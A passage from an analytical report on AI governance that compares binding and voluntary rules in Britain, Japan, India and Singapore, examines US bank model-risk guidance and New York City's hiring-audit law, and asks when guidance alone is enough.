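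Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. They often have real powers, but mostly over companies that use AI in a particular sector, not over those that develop the models. Prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator may have to wait for someone to misuse a system before it can act.

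Counts like these don't measure whether companies comply or how hard it is for them to refuse. Suppose one country has nine recommendations and one binding duty, which a regulator enforces by suspending licences, while another has ten binding duties and no inspectors. The binding share is 10% in the first country and 100% in the second, yet companies have more reason to comply in the first. Counts also depend on how finely drafters divide a text into clauses, and they give a paperwork requirement the same weight as a ban.

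### Britain, Japan, India and Singapore

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2023 the government published five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles are not legally binding, but the regulators can enforce older laws. The privacy regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Financial Conduct Authority can withdraw a firm's permission to operate. A firm that rejected their AI guidance would therefore be arguing about those laws, much as the banks did over payment protection insurance.

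The harder problem in Britain is whether the older laws fit AI agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, and found that they assume a firm's staff can foresee and control the risks of the firm's activities. But an AI agent chooses how to reach the goal it is given. If a bank's agent moved a customer's savings into an unsuitable account, the bank might accept the regulator's view of fair treatment but argue that nobody could have predicted the transfer.

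The developer may have known about the flaw, but the regulator's rules for banks may not apply to the developer. Reed and colleagues quote a review for the Financial Conduct Authority that describes a "potential gap" between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to find someone responsible. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give developers and other suppliers a share based on what each knew and could have prevented.

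Japan passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies advice. It contains no fines, so *F* and *R* are zero in the formula for open contest. A company that rejects the advice risks only *S*, the harm to its other dealings with officials.

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act formally limits even that risk by prohibiting officials from treating a company unfavourably for declining their advice. Japanese companies have long followed such advice anyway. A foreign developer with few other dealings with the government has less reason to do so, unless its conduct also breaks a law that carries penalties, such as privacy or copyright law.

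India provides a rare example of a quick public dispute over AI guidance. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Founders and investors objected publicly, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require this. The minister replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

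In November 2025 the Indian government published broader AI guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. But it used binding rules for a problem it considered urgent, and since February 2026 platforms have had to label AI-generated images, sound and video. A platform that breaks these rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which gives the ministry much more power to enforce them than it had to enforce the 2024 advisory.

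Singapore has published voluntary frameworks for AI since 2019, along with software that companies can use to test their systems. Its privacy regulator has also published guidelines on how the country's data protection law applies to AI. A company can disregard the frameworks without breaking any law, but if it disregards the guidelines, the regulator can investigate and fine it under the data protection law.

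| | Main AI documents | Binding law behind them | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Principles and regulators' guidance | Laws on data, finance, online safety and other fields | Fines, or loss of permission in some sectors |
| Japan | Promotion law and government guidelines | No penalties in the promotion law; other laws may apply | Investigation and advice |
| India | Guidelines and advisories | Information technology law, including labelling rules | Possible loss of protection from liability |
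| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and privacy guidelines | Data protection law, for the privacy guidelines | Fines for misusing personal data |

### American banks: examiners behind the guidance

Banks used statistical models long before chatbots, for example to predict which borrowers would default. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. As with the leveraged lending guidance, examiners could press banks to follow it.

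The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes what the agencies consider sound practice over the life of a model. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's borrowers will default, and 4% do. A bank that compares predictions with results will notice the error and can adjust or rebuild the model. Ideally, experts independent enough to object would have questioned the model's assumptions before the bank used it, which the agencies call "effective challenge". The agencies also recommend that banks keep an inventory of their models, monitor them, and check any bought from suppliers. How much of this a bank needs depends on how complex a model is and how heavily the bank relies on it.

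The new text followed a campaign against the 2011 guidance. In October 2019, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, as it had concluded about the leveraged lending guidance two years earlier, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019). Critics complained that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance to methods that weren't models. In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute called for its repeal. The institute also argued that outdated supervision was delaying technology to detect fraud, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025).

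The industry was divided. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the American Bankers Association wanted the agencies to update the guidance after taking public comments. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that senior model risk executives at banks opposed repeal because they wanted consistent supervision. They may also have worried about losing influence, since it is easier to stop a colleague from using a bad model if an examiner will ask about it. No bank appears to have announced that it would ignore the 2011 guidance while it was in force. Banks left the argument to their lobbyists, as Parrillo's interviews about the consequences of antagonising an examiner would suggest.

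In the new guidance, the agencies repeated their 2021 commitment not to criticise banks merely for departing from guidance. They kept the power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise a bank merely for having no inventory of its models, but could do so if the bank lost money because nobody knew that an old model was still setting loan prices.

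The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that banks should not read the exclusion as permission to do as they like, because their existing duties still apply.

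Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. By the summer of 2026 they were doing so in every routine examination, including asking how a bank would shut a system down, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions for its examiners and a way to sort AI uses by risk, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

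On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners covering what the agency now calls "super intelligence", a term from a recent presidential order that includes ordinary AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible damage from a failure grows, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

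The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that the OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence creates no expectations for banks, only considerations for examiners (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A bank therefore has little to contest openly, but it would still be unwise to meet an examiner without answers to the published questions.

Politicians disagree about how much pressure examiners should be able to apply. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Because examiners' findings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether banks are managing AI better or only getting better at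 answering questions about it.

### New York City: a binding law that is easy to avoid

New York City, by contrast, has a binding law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city began to enforce the law, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), on 5 July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The employer must repeat the audit every year.

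The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish this result and keep using the tool. But federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and a rejected candidate could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

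For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Other early counts were also low. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found published results from five companies about two months after enforcement began, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months.

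These figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some of the 391 may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it in ways the law does not cover. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. Under the city's regulations, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other considerations. An employer that weighs a score equally with an interview can conclude that it needs no audit.

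Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to tell anyone. Nobody outside a company can see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, whereas someone checking cookies can load a web page and count them. The investigators could not tell lawful employers from unlawful ones, which is why their paper has "null" in its title.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit result private. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that a company's lawyers might consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination. If so, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers with poor results are the least likely to publish them.

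*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones. The maximum is $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,000. That might worry many employers if they expected the city to notice. If the chance of detection were 5%, the expected penalty would be only about $27,000, which an employer may prefer to the cost of an audit and the risk of a discrimination suit.

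The city's enforcement posed little risk to employers. An audit by New York State's comptroller covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In December 2025 the auditors concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate checks on companies (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

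RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reported that the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had particular trouble catching employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

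An employer in New York doesn't need to contest the law openly, because it can quietly decide, perhaps correctly, that its software falls outside the definition. The city could change this by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. It would be easier to prove that a declaration was false than that an employer had misjudged how much a tool "assists", and the city would learn from the declarations where employers disagree with its definition.

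### When is guidance enough?

The speed and flexibility of guidance are especially useful for AI, because nobody yet knows what good AI rules look like. India's technology ministry withdrew its permission requirement in two weeks, and the OCC calls its framework a "living document" that it intends to update regularly.

Guidance can also do companies less harm than binding rules when the regulator is mistaken. A bank with an unusual but sensible way of checking its models can explain it to an examiner, whereas a detailed regulation might force the bank to use a worse method. Regulators can learn from these explanations before deciding what to require.

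But regulators don't always use this flexibility. The American agencies kept their 2011 guidance on models for 15 years, through most of the development of modern AI.

The more serious objection is that guidance works only on companies willing to follow it, and those that profit most from a practice have the most reason to refuse. How much this matters depends on how the harm is spread across companies. Suppose 100 companies each cause the same amount of harm, and 95 follow the guidance. The guidance prevents 95% of the harm, so a binding rule could add little. But if one of the five that refuse causes most of the harm, the guidance prevents less than half of it, even though the compliance rate is the same.

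Poorly labelled chatbots are closer to the first situation, so voluntary guidance is a reasonable way to start with them. A highly capable model that can help someone attack a computer network is closer to the second, because one careless developer could undo the caution of all the others. In that situation, a government that waits until a developer refuses to follow the guidance before asking for legal powers may get them too late, since its legislature could need a year or more to act.

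Refusals can also spread. If a company runs the recommended tests and loses customers to a competitor that skipped them, it has less reason to follow the guidance next time.

### How long the disputes have lasted

Only India's advisory produced a clear public clash between companies and a government. The figures for the others start in April 2011, when American regulators published their guidance on models, and in July 2023, when New York began enforcement.

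| | Time to binding act | Time to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | None apparent that rested on the guidance alone | About 180 months, to its replacement |
| New York City's hiring law | None apparent after about 41 months | Not established |
| India's advisory | None | About half a month, to the end of the permission requirement |

The American agencies replaced their guidance about 12 months after the Bank Policy Institute called for its repeal in April 2025. No comparable figures exist for Britain, Japan or Singapore because no company appears to have openly rejected their AI guidance and continued as before.
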